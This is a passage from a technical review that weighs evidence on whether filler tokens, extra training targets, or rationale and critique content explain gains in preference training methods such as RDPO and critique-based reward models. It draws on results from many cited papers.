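Since 2025, several groups have found gains from filler in models not trained to use it. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted runs of spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes or padding tokens into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC, which covers science. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained up to 12.4 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained far less.

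The 12.4-point gap is the best result from many combinations of character and length, so it overstates the method's benefit, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large on more than a thousand questions. In the mathematics tests, filler worked considerably better just before the word "Answer:" than just after it, where a model tends to continue the row of blanks. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

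Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested filler tokens on some of the largest commercial models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) says his results reversed the earlier conclusion about such models. On questions that require three linked facts, 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues moved to open models, whose internal vectors they could inspect. They showed each model five solved examples containing filler, then a question followed by filler and a prompt for the answer. These are the accuracies without filler and with it:

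| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts added (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter from a fact (the last letter of a state capital) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

On the first task, dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, while scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse. An orderly sequence seems to help by not interfering with the model's computation. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and none on addition, so the effect isn't universal among large models.

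Filler placed before the question gave no gain. This fits the width account, because the model processes each token without access to later ones, so its computation at dots placed before the question cannot use the question.

Brauer and colleagues also found the intermediate values inside the model. In the two-fact task, they could decode the first fact from the early dots, the second from later ones, and the sum just before the answer. They then copied what the model had computed at the dots for one question into its run on another. With 100 dots in the one-fact task, the model gave the answer to the question they had copied from 13% of the time, so the dots held information that the answer depended on.

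The computation also fit the theory. For the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as when DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before it was written. Several of these tasks involve dependent steps, but the chains are short enough to fit within the model's layers.

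In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) give reasons to doubt that extra computation explains every such gain. They tested 13 large models with 17 kinds of filler on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 points, but the best filler depended on the model, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm when the prompt had no examples helped the most when it had five or ten.

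In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens' access to everything before them, and the gain on multiplication remained, so those tokens cannot have been processing the question. They suggest that the filler changed how the model distributed its attention or moved the answer to a different position. Filler can also change how a model responds. When the filler was a list of animals or colors, Qwen3.5-397B wrote at length instead of giving short answers, and its accuracy on multiplication fell from about 91% to almost zero.

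The transplants are better evidence of real computation than the accuracy gains, because they trace specific values from the dots to the answer. But they cover only two models, and only questions with clear intermediate values. A raw gain from filler on a new task, such as judging responses, could have either cause, and telling them apart requires checking whether the gain persists when the filler tokens cannot attend to the pair of responses.

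### Blank rationales in fine-tuning

In the closest fine-tuning control, Zhu and colleagues replaced rationales with blanks, and accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone. They used LLaMA-2-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and which person or object a gap in a sentence refers to. Each blank was a row of 55, 38 or 32 numbered "think" tokens, depending on the task, to match the length of the average rationale.

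On the Quora task, real rationales lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The blanks caused no such drop, but the extra computation did not help either.

Two of these tasks resemble preference judgments because the model compares two pieces of text and gives one of two answers. The result therefore counts somewhat against the idea that a 7-billion-parameter judge would improve just by having more tokens to process. Given Goyal and colleagues' results, it is also the result one would expect from a model that was given blank tokens only in fine-tuning.

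Zhu and colleagues did not run the control with blanks on GSM8K or ARC, where it would have been most informative. Real rationales raised accuracy by 51 points on GSM8K and also helped on ARC, so there were gains to explain, unlike in tasks where real rationales don't help. If blanks had recovered a good part of those gains, width would explain that part. If they had recovered nothing, the gains would have to come from the meaning of the steps or from the depth that written steps provide.

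A model that feeds its own words back in gains depth, but it can build on a false step as well as a correct one. Blank tokens can't mislead it in this way. Zhu and colleagues read 100 cases in which the model with rationales was wrong and the model trained on answers was right. In 57 of them the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the problem. In the other 2, a sound rationale led to the wrong conclusion.

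### What a reward model should do

When a reward model reads a critique, the critique comes after the response and before the score, which is where filler has worked in other tasks. A row of dots as long as the critique gives the model the same width and depth. If computation is all that matters, the dots should raise accuracy as much as the critique does, and so should a second copy of the response. Baherwani and colleagues note that Greenblatt used repetition in a similar way and found that repeating the question can help.

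Ye and colleagues found that critiques from GPT-4 Turbo saved about twice as many ordinary pairs as critiques from Command R+. If only the extra tokens mattered, the quality of the critic should make no difference. Differences in length could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because adding filler helps less and less and eventually hurts. Extra computational width may still contribute to the gain from either critic.

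When the reward model writes its own rationale, replacing the text with dots gives it as much parallel computation but not as many sequential steps. Dots should therefore do better than an immediate verdict but worse than written reasoning. They should fall furthest behind on pairs that need long chains of dependent steps, such as two solutions to a hard math problem, and come close to written text on pairs that need several independent checks. Extra tokens should hardly help on the kidney pair, because a judge can see at once that one answer is direct and the other is padded.

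The reward model's size and training should also matter. The clearest evidence that models compute over filler tokens comes from models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while many reward models have 7 or 8 billion. But Jang and colleagues saw the largest gain in their smallest model, so size alone doesn't determine the effect. Training may not help much. Baherwani and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B, and neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

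A search of papers published since 2025 found no test of filler tokens on a reward model or a language model used as a judge. The closest evidence is an experiment in *JudgeLRM* (2025), which trains judges by reinforcement learning to reason before they score. In one version, the judge received a bonus of 0.2 if its reasoning exceeded 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 if it reached the maximum length. Agreement with human annotators fell by about 3%.

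That counts against the simplest form of the computation view, which holds that more tokens before the verdict make the verdict better. But the added tokens were words, which can mislead a judge in a way that filler dots would not, and the bonus gave the judge a goal other than accuracy. During *JudgeLRM*'s ordinary training, which had no such bonus, reasoning also grew longer as the judges improved, but the added length may not have caused the improvement.

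### Why this cannot explain RDPO

Extra tokens before the verdict can't explain RDPO's gains when the trained model answers a user, because it writes no rationale then. For a question of $K$ tokens, it computes $K$ vectors in each of $L$ layers, just as a model trained with ordinary DPO does. Its responses were also shorter, so it used less computation per answer.

No response or verdict uses the computation over the rationale's tokens in training either. RDPO's DPO term compares the two responses without the rationale in the context. The other term places the rationale after the pair and the label, with nothing following it.

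One possible way around this is that training with extra tokens improves the weights, and the benefit remains when the tokens are removed. Goyal and colleagues' models with pauses only in pretraining test this idea, and they showed a clear gain on just two of nine tasks. Those models could also use each pause when predicting the words after it, so learning to compute there could improve their predictions. RDPO offers no such benefit, but it adds 60 words to predict for every pair, and each one changes the weights.

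## The case that rationales help as extra training signal

At 60 tokens per rationale, RDPO's 12,000 pairs give the model about 720,000 extra tokens to predict. Learning to predict them might help even if the rationales explain nothing. On this view, rationales help because they supply more training targets, limit a drift that DPO causes, shorten the model's responses, or pass on a stronger model's knowledge. A developer could get some of these benefits without rationales.

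### How DPO drifts

DPO's loss depends only on the change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. Raising the log-probability of the short kidney answer by 2 and lowering that of the long one by 3 gives the same loss as lowering the short one's by 5 and the long one's by 10. A model can therefore fit the preference while becoming less likely to write the preferred answer.

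*From r to Q* (2024) explains why this should happen when supervised training on the chosen responses comes before DPO, as it did in Just and colleagues' experiments. After that first stage, the chosen responses are roughly what the reference model would write. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

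The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so any change to the model lowers the average log-ratio. If the reference model gives two good answers 50% each and DPO moves them to 80% and 20%, the average log-ratio is $\tfrac12 \ln 1.6 + \tfrac12 \ln 0.4$, or −0.22. In the paper's experiments, the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Without the supervised stage, there was little trend.

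*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the one the model was already most confident about. That response may be neither of the two in the preference pair. DPO can also reduce general ability. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), it lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on all seven common-sense and knowledge benchmarks, by 2.8 points on average.

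### A supervised loss beside DPO

A common remedy is to keep training on the chosen response while DPO runs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

*3D-Properties* (2024) explains this through gradients. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the DPO gradient that raises the chosen response's probability vanishes, but the added term keeps raising that probability.

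The gains can be large in mathematics, where the chosen responses are correct worked solutions. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 61.8% on GSM8K after ordinary DPO. One round with the added loss gave 73.1%, but that model had also started from supervised training on the chosen solutions. The 11-point gap therefore reflects two kinds of supervised training, neither of which used preference rationales. The full method, which repeats training over several rounds with newly generated pairs, reached 81.6%.

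For general instructions, the benefit looks smaller. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with five values of $\lambda$, the weight on the supervised term, from 0.01 to 0.5. The best value, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. Even this 1.8-point gain may be overstated, because the weight was chosen on the same benchmark. The search stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the supervised term was about as large as the DPO term at the start of training. RDPO's weight of 2 applies to a different text, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but RDPO's added term is unlikely to be a minor correction.

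Extra supervision can make training steadier, but it can also lead to overfitting. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that a fixed weight lets the supervised term dominate as training goes on, which raises the risk of overfitting. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that the effect depended on the task. Training was steadier, but the model may have overfit simple examples. In video generation, the added term in *Reg-DPO* (2025) smoothed sharp swings in the DPO loss.

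There is also evidence that DPO itself works largely by imitation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds that DPO's results depend most on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. It also shows that an online version of DPO effectively reduces to supervised training on the chosen responses.

### The baseline RDPO needs

In Just and colleagues' experiments, both models went through the same supervised pass, but only RDPO kept a supervised loss afterward. RDPO therefore differs from the DPO baseline both in having an extra supervised loss and in applying that loss to a rationale. Comparing RDPO with DPO plus a supervised loss on the chosen response would show whether the rationale adds anything beyond the extra loss.

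This baseline takes one line to set up in TRL, a widely used training library, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting. The baseline also provides about three times as many target tokens as a 60-token rationale, since Orca's chosen responses average 784 characters, or roughly 200 tokens.

Rationales that a model writes itself may restrain drift in a more specific way. Suppose the original model $\pi_0$ samples a rationale $z$ for each labeled pair. The average loss on those rationales is

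$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\big] = H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first part, the entropy of the original model's rationales, is constant. The second is smallest when the trained model explains preferences exactly as the original did. With enough samples, training on this term therefore teaches the model nothing new and only pulls it back toward the original when other training moves it away. The equality is exact only for unfiltered samples, and the term constrains the model's explanations directly but its answers only through shared weights. Still, this pull toward the original would help explain why a model did slightly better with its own rationales than with another model's.

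The results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, could have the same cause. RDPO scored 35.7% against DPO's 34.9% after training on Orca, and 33.1% against 31.5% after training on UltraFeedback. Just and colleagues connect the difference to hallucination in DPO's long outputs, but one would also expect gaps of one or two points if the RDPO model had drifted less.

The ORPO experiment comes closest to the missing comparison, because ORPO's loss already includes a supervised term on the chosen response. Adding rationales still improved its win rate, so that term doesn't seem to capture the whole benefit. But ORPO may be easy to improve on, since it made Mistral worse than the original model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Just and colleagues suggest this may be due to ORPO's lack of a reference model. Training on rationales that Mistral had written itself could have acted as a substitute by keeping the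 model close to its original behavior. That alone can't explain why the model trained with rationales did better than the original, but it could have let the useful part of ORPO's training take effect.

### What the length gap means

RDPO's responses were much shorter than DPO's on both datasets. These are average lengths in characters, assuming that Just and colleagues measured the models' outputs in the same unit as the datasets:

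| | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | DPO's outputs | RDPO's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

The Orca gap is more than fivefold, and a judge told to favor concise answers could prefer RDPO on most prompts even if the two models' answers were equally good.

Drift is the more likely cause of DPO's long responses on Orca. The labels can't have caused them, since the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, RDPO's average response length is within six characters of the chosen responses' average. Any supervised loss that stopped the drift might produce about the same length. But on Orca, RDPO's average is less than half that of the chosen responses, so imitating them can't explain its length there.

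One possible cause is what the rationales say about length. Just and colleagues observe that responses become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. If a model learns to answer briefly from sentences like those in the general kidney rationale, it has learned from their meaning, so the effect counts as content rather than a side effect of training. The lesson is also accurate, since Orca's preferences do favor brief answers.

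That reply is sound, but it leaves a much weaker claim. The 12,000 rationales repeat a single lesson, "be brief", and a length penalty could train a model to be brief without explaining any pair. The lesson also happened to match the judge's instructions. Rationales that praised thoroughness might have explained other preferences just as well and still lowered the win rate.

The length of the rationales could matter too, because heavy training on short texts might teach a model to stop early regardless of what the texts mean. The two kidney rationales are about 310 and 600 characters long, and RDPO's average Orca response falls between them. However, Just and colleagues show an RDPO model writing as much as the DPO model when the prompt asks for an article. In another example, the prompt asks for a tweet with a single sentiment. The DPO model wrote tweets for every sentiment, while the RDPO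 model wrote only the one requested, so its shorter response was better. These examples are hand-picked, however.

AlpacaEval 2.0 largely removes the length confound. Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Orca pairs and had GPT-4 Turbo judge their answers to general instructions. The average answer length was 1,759 for DPO and 1,750 for RDPO with Mistral, and 1,632 and 1,627 with Llama. RDPO raised both the raw win rate and the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the judge would choose if both answers were equally long. Raw win rates on this benchmark tend to favor longer answers, so RDPO's slightly shorter answers gave it no advantage.

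Extra supervision could explain the part of RDPO's gain that brevity can't, since a supervised loss on the chosen responses, without rationales, also raised a length-controlled win rate.

Oddly, the same base model and training data produced a fivefold length gap on Orca's prompts and almost none on AlpacaEval's. Many Orca prompts have short correct answers, such as which organs secrete certain hormones, while AlpacaEval's are more open. If RDPO taught the model to be brief only when a short answer is enough, that is more useful than a habit of stopping early. But the two tests may have used models with different training settings.

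### Rationales placed after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied rationales that come after the answer. RDPO similarly puts rationales after the label, but in preference training. This study used distillation, in which a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received multiple-choice questions with the correct answers and wrote a rationale for each. Three students with about 2 billion parameters or fewer then learned to write both the rationale and the answer. When the answer comes first, a student can stop there at test time without writing the rationale.

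These are the averages over the three students and three sets of questions:

| What the student learned to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 73.2% |
| Scrambled rationale, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled rationale | 72.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens from the rationale | 74.2% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8% |

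Rationales worked better after the answer than before it in all nine combinations of student and question set. Since the students wrote nothing before answering, the gain must have come through their weights. Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the layers of GPT-2, one of the students, on questions that all its versions got right. In 80% of these cases, the version trained to write rationales after answers gave the correct answer a probability above 60% by layer 32. The version trained on answers alone did not reach the same mark until layer 44.

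Extra computation alone helped less than rationales did. When Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless tokens before GPT-2's answers, accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never matched the accuracy with rationales.

Scrambling the words within each rationale severely hurt performance when the rationale came before the answer, because the student had to write gibberish and then answer from it. When the rationale came after the answer, scrambling lowered performance by about one point. This test differs from moving whole rationales between examples, because every word still belongs to its own question. The students also kept some of the gain when random masks covered more than half of the rationale's tokens, as long as the rationale came after the answer.

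To find the key tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues measured how strongly each token in a rationale influenced a model's answer and kept the top 15, out of an average of 36. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the key tokens from the rationale include "body builders more strength" and "throw baseball faster". Scrambling even the key tokens made almost no difference.

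So the students needed the right words, but not a coherent argument. The 15 words similar to the answer supplied just as many tokens to predict and produced no gain, which is strong evidence against the idea that any added text will do. The text that helped connected the question to its answer, as "Body builders more strength" does even without grammar. Words that human annotators picked as important also helped, but less than the automatic selection, so the parts of a rationale that people find most explanatory are apparently not quite the parts a model learns most from. On the baseball question's dataset, accuracy averaged 70% with answers alone, 73% with the human selection and 78% with the automatic one.

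Preference rationales might not survive scrambling as well. A rationale usually compares two responses, and once its words are out of order, "the first is direct and the second is padded" no longer shows which response is which. A model could still learn that words like "direct" and "padded" matter in judging answers, and that may be most of what RDPO's general rationales teach. Just and colleagues did not try scrambling words within a rationale.

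The students' teacher, Mistral, also had several times as many parameters as they did, and it may have supplied facts they lacked, such as that bodybuilders tend to be strong. RDPO's gains don't depend on such a teacher, so the two methods could be working for different reasons.

### Critiques from a stronger model

The effect of a stronger model is easier to see in Ye and colleagues' 2024 experiments, because they varied the critic. Their reward models only read the critiques, so extra tokens to predict can't explain the results. The training data was 5,000 human preferences between chatbot responses, and the annotators had rated 87% of the chosen responses only "slightly better". Using critiques from six critics, Ye and colleagues trained reward models from three starting points and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better responses. This is the accuracy on its reasoning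 category, which covers code and mathematics:

| Critic | LLaMA-2-7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R | 58.8% | 78.7% | 87.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.8% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 66.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

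Strong critics improved both base models' reasoning scores, with GPT-4 Turbo adding 20 points to one and 13 to the other. The weakest critic lowered the smaller model's score by 11 points on reasoning and 21 on safety. This fits the idea that a reward model picks up its critic's knowledge, including its mistakes. Command R, which Ye and colleagues believe had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, did worse on reasoning with every critic.

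The claim that one critique is worth 40 ordinary pairs is weaker than these results. It rests on an average over RewardBench's four categories. Ye and colleagues put the smaller model's average gain from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques at 16 points, but weighting their category results equally gives 8. With 5,000 pairs and no critiques, the base models also ranked only 20% and 25% of ordinary chat pairs correctly, far below chance, though accuracy reached 91% with more data. Any estimate of how many pairs a critique is worth therefore depends heavily on how much data the models need to recover in this category. With Command R+'s critiques, the overall advantage had disappeared by about 200,000 pairs.

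### Reasons or a leaked verdict?

The critics did not see the human labels, so they could leak only their own opinions. They were prompted to write a short paragraph on how helpful and correct a response was, which is hard to do without praise or blame. A reward model that relied on this tone would not need to determine whether "names no hormone" was true of the kidney answer, or whether it mattered.

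Command R's results suggest that something like this happened. Without critiques, the reward model built on it ranked 90.3% of the reasoning pairs correctly. With Command R+'s critiques added to the same prompts and responses, its accuracy fell to 72.8%. In only 155 training steps, it had apparently learned to rely on the critiques over better evidence. A critique's favorable or unfavorable tone is probably the easiest part to learn to rely on, but false reasons, such as a reported bug in correct code, could do similar damage.

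The ranking of critics doesn't settle the question, because a better critic tends to have both better reasons and better opinions. Ye and colleagues' test of Command R+'s own scores doesn't settle it either. The model's accuracy on reasoning rose from 6.7% to 36.9% when it wrote a critique before scoring, which they take as evidence that critiques improve judgment. But much of the rise may have come from breaking ties, and 36.9% is still below chance.

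Replacing each critique with "this is a good response" or "this is a poor response" would measure how much the critic's opinion contributes on its own. Removing the opinion and keeping the reasons is harder, because a reason such as "the third line of the calculation is wrong" also implies a verdict, and a reward model could simply count the faults. But the model can check a stated fault against the response, which it can't do with general praise. A reward model that uses the reasons should therefore sometimes disagree with the critic, particularly when the fault is imaginary or trivial. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether this happens, so the test is to count how often the reward model chooses the right response in pairs where the critic favored the wrong one.

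## What happens when the rationale does not fit the pair

Shuffling moves each rationale to a different pair, so the gains from rationales should remain if they come from the extra tokens and disappear if they come from the reasons.

### Shuffled and opposite rationales in RDPO

Just and colleagues shuffled their detailed rationales for Orca, so that the kidney question might come with an explanation of the salaries on a TV show. They trained one RDPO model on the shuffled rationales and another on the originals, then compared the two models' answers. The model trained on the originals won 99% of the comparisons and lost less than 1%.

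They also kept each rationale with its own pair but reversed its meaning. For the kidney pair, the reversed rationale might be that the chosen response won because it failed to answer the question directly. The model trained on the reversed rationales won 10% of comparisons against the one trained on the originals and lost 87%.

The shuffled result rules out the idea that any text of the right length and style will do. Both models were trained to predict the same set of rationales, so if predicting them were enough, they should have performed equally well. A leaked verdict can't explain the result either. RDPO's rationales always defend the chosen response, and the three detailed ones that Just and colleagues print all praise "the assistant's response", so a rationale moved to another pair still favors the chosen response, but its reasons no longer fit.

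But the test doesn't show how much the original rationales add, because Just and colleagues don't compare the shuffled model with ordinary DPO. DPO wins roughly 40% of comparisons against RDPO with the original rationales. If shuffling had only removed the benefit of the rationales, the shuffled model would also have won about 40%. It won less than 1%, which means that the shuffled rationales harmed the model.

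The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much worse the shuffled model is than DPO. Against the original RDPO model, DPO's odds of winning are 2 to 3 and the shuffled model's are at best 1 to 99. Dividing the second by the first gives the shuffled model odds of at best 1 to 66 against DPO, or a win rate of about 1.5%. The same method gives it a win rate of about 2% against the supervised model that training started from, so training with shuffled rationales seems to have left the model worse than it was before preference training.

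On the formula's logarithmic scale, RDPO leads DPO by 0.4 and the shuffled model by at least 4.6. So only about 9% of the gap between original and shuffled rationales is a gain over having no rationale, and the rest is harm from the shuffled rationales. For opposite rationales, the gain is about 19% of the gap. Real judgments may not combine as the formula assumes, but a more careful method probably wouldn't eliminate a tenfold difference.

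Win rates also exaggerate faults that appear in every answer, because they measure how often one answer is better, not by how much. If the shuffled model ended each answer with an irrelevant sentence, it would lose nearly every comparison even if the answers were otherwise as good. A score below 1% could therefore mean that the model wrote nonsense or that it repeated one fault in otherwise good answers.

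The shuffled result doesn't separate content from drift either, because both accounts predict that shuffling hurts. Training Mistral on rationales it wrote itself can limit drift, but only if the model would have written each one for the pair it accompanies. A rationale about kidneys is far less probable next to a question about salaries, so the same loss term that limited drift would now increase it.

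The opposite rationales are better evidence that meaning matters. They stay on topic and reuse most of the same words, so the original model should assign them a much higher probability than shuffled ones, yet they still did great harm. A model that learns to call indirect, padded answers better may well write more of them, and the judge favored concise ones. This shows that false reasons can mislead a model, but not that true reasons help it. It also doesn't show that wrong reasons do less harm than irrelevant ones, because Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales but reversed the general ones.

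### Learning to write a text and learning from reading it

The loss itself suggests why shuffled rationales do so much damage in RDPO. Write $s$ for a prompt with its labeled pair and $p(z)$ for the share of the dataset's rationales that are $z$. After shuffling, the rationale no longer depends on $s$, so the average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid s)\big] = H(R) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

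The first part is constant. The second reaches zero only if the probability the model gives each rationale doesn't depend on the pair, so the model does best by ignoring the question and both answers. Learning to ignore them is bad for a model that has to answer questions.

A model that only reads the text can avoid this problem more easily. Suppose it must produce an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with an unrelated text $z$ beside it. The loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is lowest when the answer doesn't depend on $z$, so the model learns to ignore $z$ and keeps using $x$. With enough training, it should do about as well as if $z$ were blank.

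Shuffling should therefore hurt most when the model has to write the rationale, little else in training keeps it attending to the prompt, and the test covers everything it writes. When the model only reads the rationale, shuffling should do little lasting harm, though a model that already tends to rely on critiques may take time to stop relying on them.

### A comparison that includes models without rationales

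Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, ran the comparison missing from the RDPO experiments. Their task was natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The family is sitting down for dinner" contradicts a sentence about a couple playing in the tide with their son. The human-written rationale is that the family can't do both at once.

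The models learned to write the label and then the rationale. As in RDPO, the rationale was a training target that could not affect the answer through extra computation. Ross and colleagues wanted to know whether such text merely regularizes a model, in which case even rationales that explain nothing might help. They trained BART-large, a model with a few hundred million parameters, on 1,000 examples with the original rationales, with shuffled ones and with none. These are the averages over five runs, with standard errors:

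| Test | Accuracy without rationales | Change with original rationales | Change with shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.6% | +1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.4 |
| Sentences edited to change the label (CAD) | 71.2% | +1.8 ± 0.3 | −2.1 ± 0.5 |
| Items that can't be solved from one sentence alone | 73.7% | +1.6 ± 0.4 | −1.8 ± 0.5 |
| Items on which common cues mislead | 73.8% | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.5 ± 1.6 |
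| Misleading sentence structure (HANS) | 50.2% | +0.4 ± 0.2 | +0.9 ± 0.5 |

The cues in the fourth row include single words. For instance, "nobody" usually appears in training examples labeled as contradictions, so a model can often guess the label from that word.

On every test but HANS, the original rationales helped and the shuffled ones hurt, though the harm on the first and fourth tests is within two standard errors of zero. Ross and colleagues report a similar trend for three other models. This counts against simple regularization as the explanation. It also shows that comparing original rationales only with shuffled ones would be misleading. On the edited sentences, original rationales beat shuffled ones by 3.9 points but no rationales by only 1.8. Across the first four tests, the gain over no rationales is 45% to 64% of the gap between original and shuffled, so using shuffled rationales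 as the baseline would roughly double the apparent benefit in most cases.

Shuffled rationales scored 0.4 points higher than the originals on HANS, but that difference is smaller than its standard error, so it isn't clear evidence of an exception. HANS also can't show which rationales are better here, because it has two possible answers and all three versions of the model scored close to chance.

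Shuffling did far less harm here than in RDPO, even though both models had to write the rationales. Ross and colleagues kept a copy of each example without its rationale, so half the training inputs trained the model only on the task. The model wrote the label before the rationale, and the test measured only the label. RDPO's judge compared entire answers, where any bad habit learned from the shuffled rationales would be visible.

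Ross and colleagues also controlled for length, but in a different experiment, which used multiple-choice questions such as where to get a dog if you don't have one. Some rationales explained why the right answer ("pet store") was right, others explained why the wrong answers were wrong (a rug is a floor covering), and a third set did both. With 1,000 examples, explaining the right answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1 points and explaining both lowered it by 2.3.

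The explanations of the right answer were also shorter, averaging 29 tokens against 60 and 62 for the other two kinds. Ross and colleagues capped the longer kinds at 96 tokens, the maximum for the short kind, and both still lowered accuracy. They conclude that content matters and length doesn't. But that cap leaves a typical 60-token rationale untouched, so the longer kinds probably remained about twice as long on average. It also cuts off the ends of some arguments. The control makes length a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

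These rationales were matched to their questions, but two of the three kinds still lowered accuracy. So a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a rationale didn't fit its question. This result also matters for preference training, where a rationale usually has to discuss the rejected response as well as the chosen one. Ross and colleagues suggest that text helps more when its topic is closer to the right answer. The amount of data also mattered, and with much larger training sets for the inference task, the original rationales made most of the other models worse on items with misleading cues.

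### Critiques that the model only reads

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested mismatched text that a model reads in training but never writes, in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. A student model answers a question, and a larger teacher model critiques that answer and writes a better one. The student learns to produce the better answer from the question, its own answer and the critique. At test time it sees only the question. The critique adds no tokens for the student to predict in training and no computation at test time, so it can help only by changing what the student learns from the teacher's answer.

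For about 10,000 problems, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues kept the student's answers and the teacher's improved answers fixed and changed only the critique. One version of the student read the critique of its own answer, another read a real critique from an unrelated problem, and another always read "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the four tests are sets of mathematics problems. The scores for the three trained versions are averages over three runs:

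| Critique read in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base model) | 85.3% | 50.6% | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Critique of the student's own answer | 85.5% | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Critique from another problem | 85.6% | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| One fixed sentence | 85.7% | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

On GSM8K, the three trained versions scored about the same, and none improved on the base model's 85.3%. Because training didn't help there, we can't tell from that test whether the critique's content matters. On the other three tests, the version trained with relevant critiques scored highest, followed by the one with the fixed sentence and then the one with borrowed critiques.

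Some of these gaps amount to only a few problems. AMC23 has 40 problems, so the 5-point lead of relevant critiques over the fixed sentence is two problems. On AIME 2024, which has 30, the lead is slightly more than one problem, and the borrowed critiques trail the fixed sentence by a third of a problem. On MATH-500, which has 500, relevant critiques lead the fixed sentence by 1.5 points. The spread between runs is about half a point, but that doesn't include the variation that would come from using different problems. The consistent order and the large gap on AMC23 make it likely that the critique's content had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

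Much of the improvement didn't require a specific critique. On MATH-500, training with relevant critiques added 4.9 points to the base model's score, and training with the fixed sentence added 3.4. On AMC23 and AIME 2024, training with the fixed sentence produced about half as much improvement as training with relevant critiques. The model trained with the fixed sentence presumably improved because of the teacher's answers, which were the same in all three versions.

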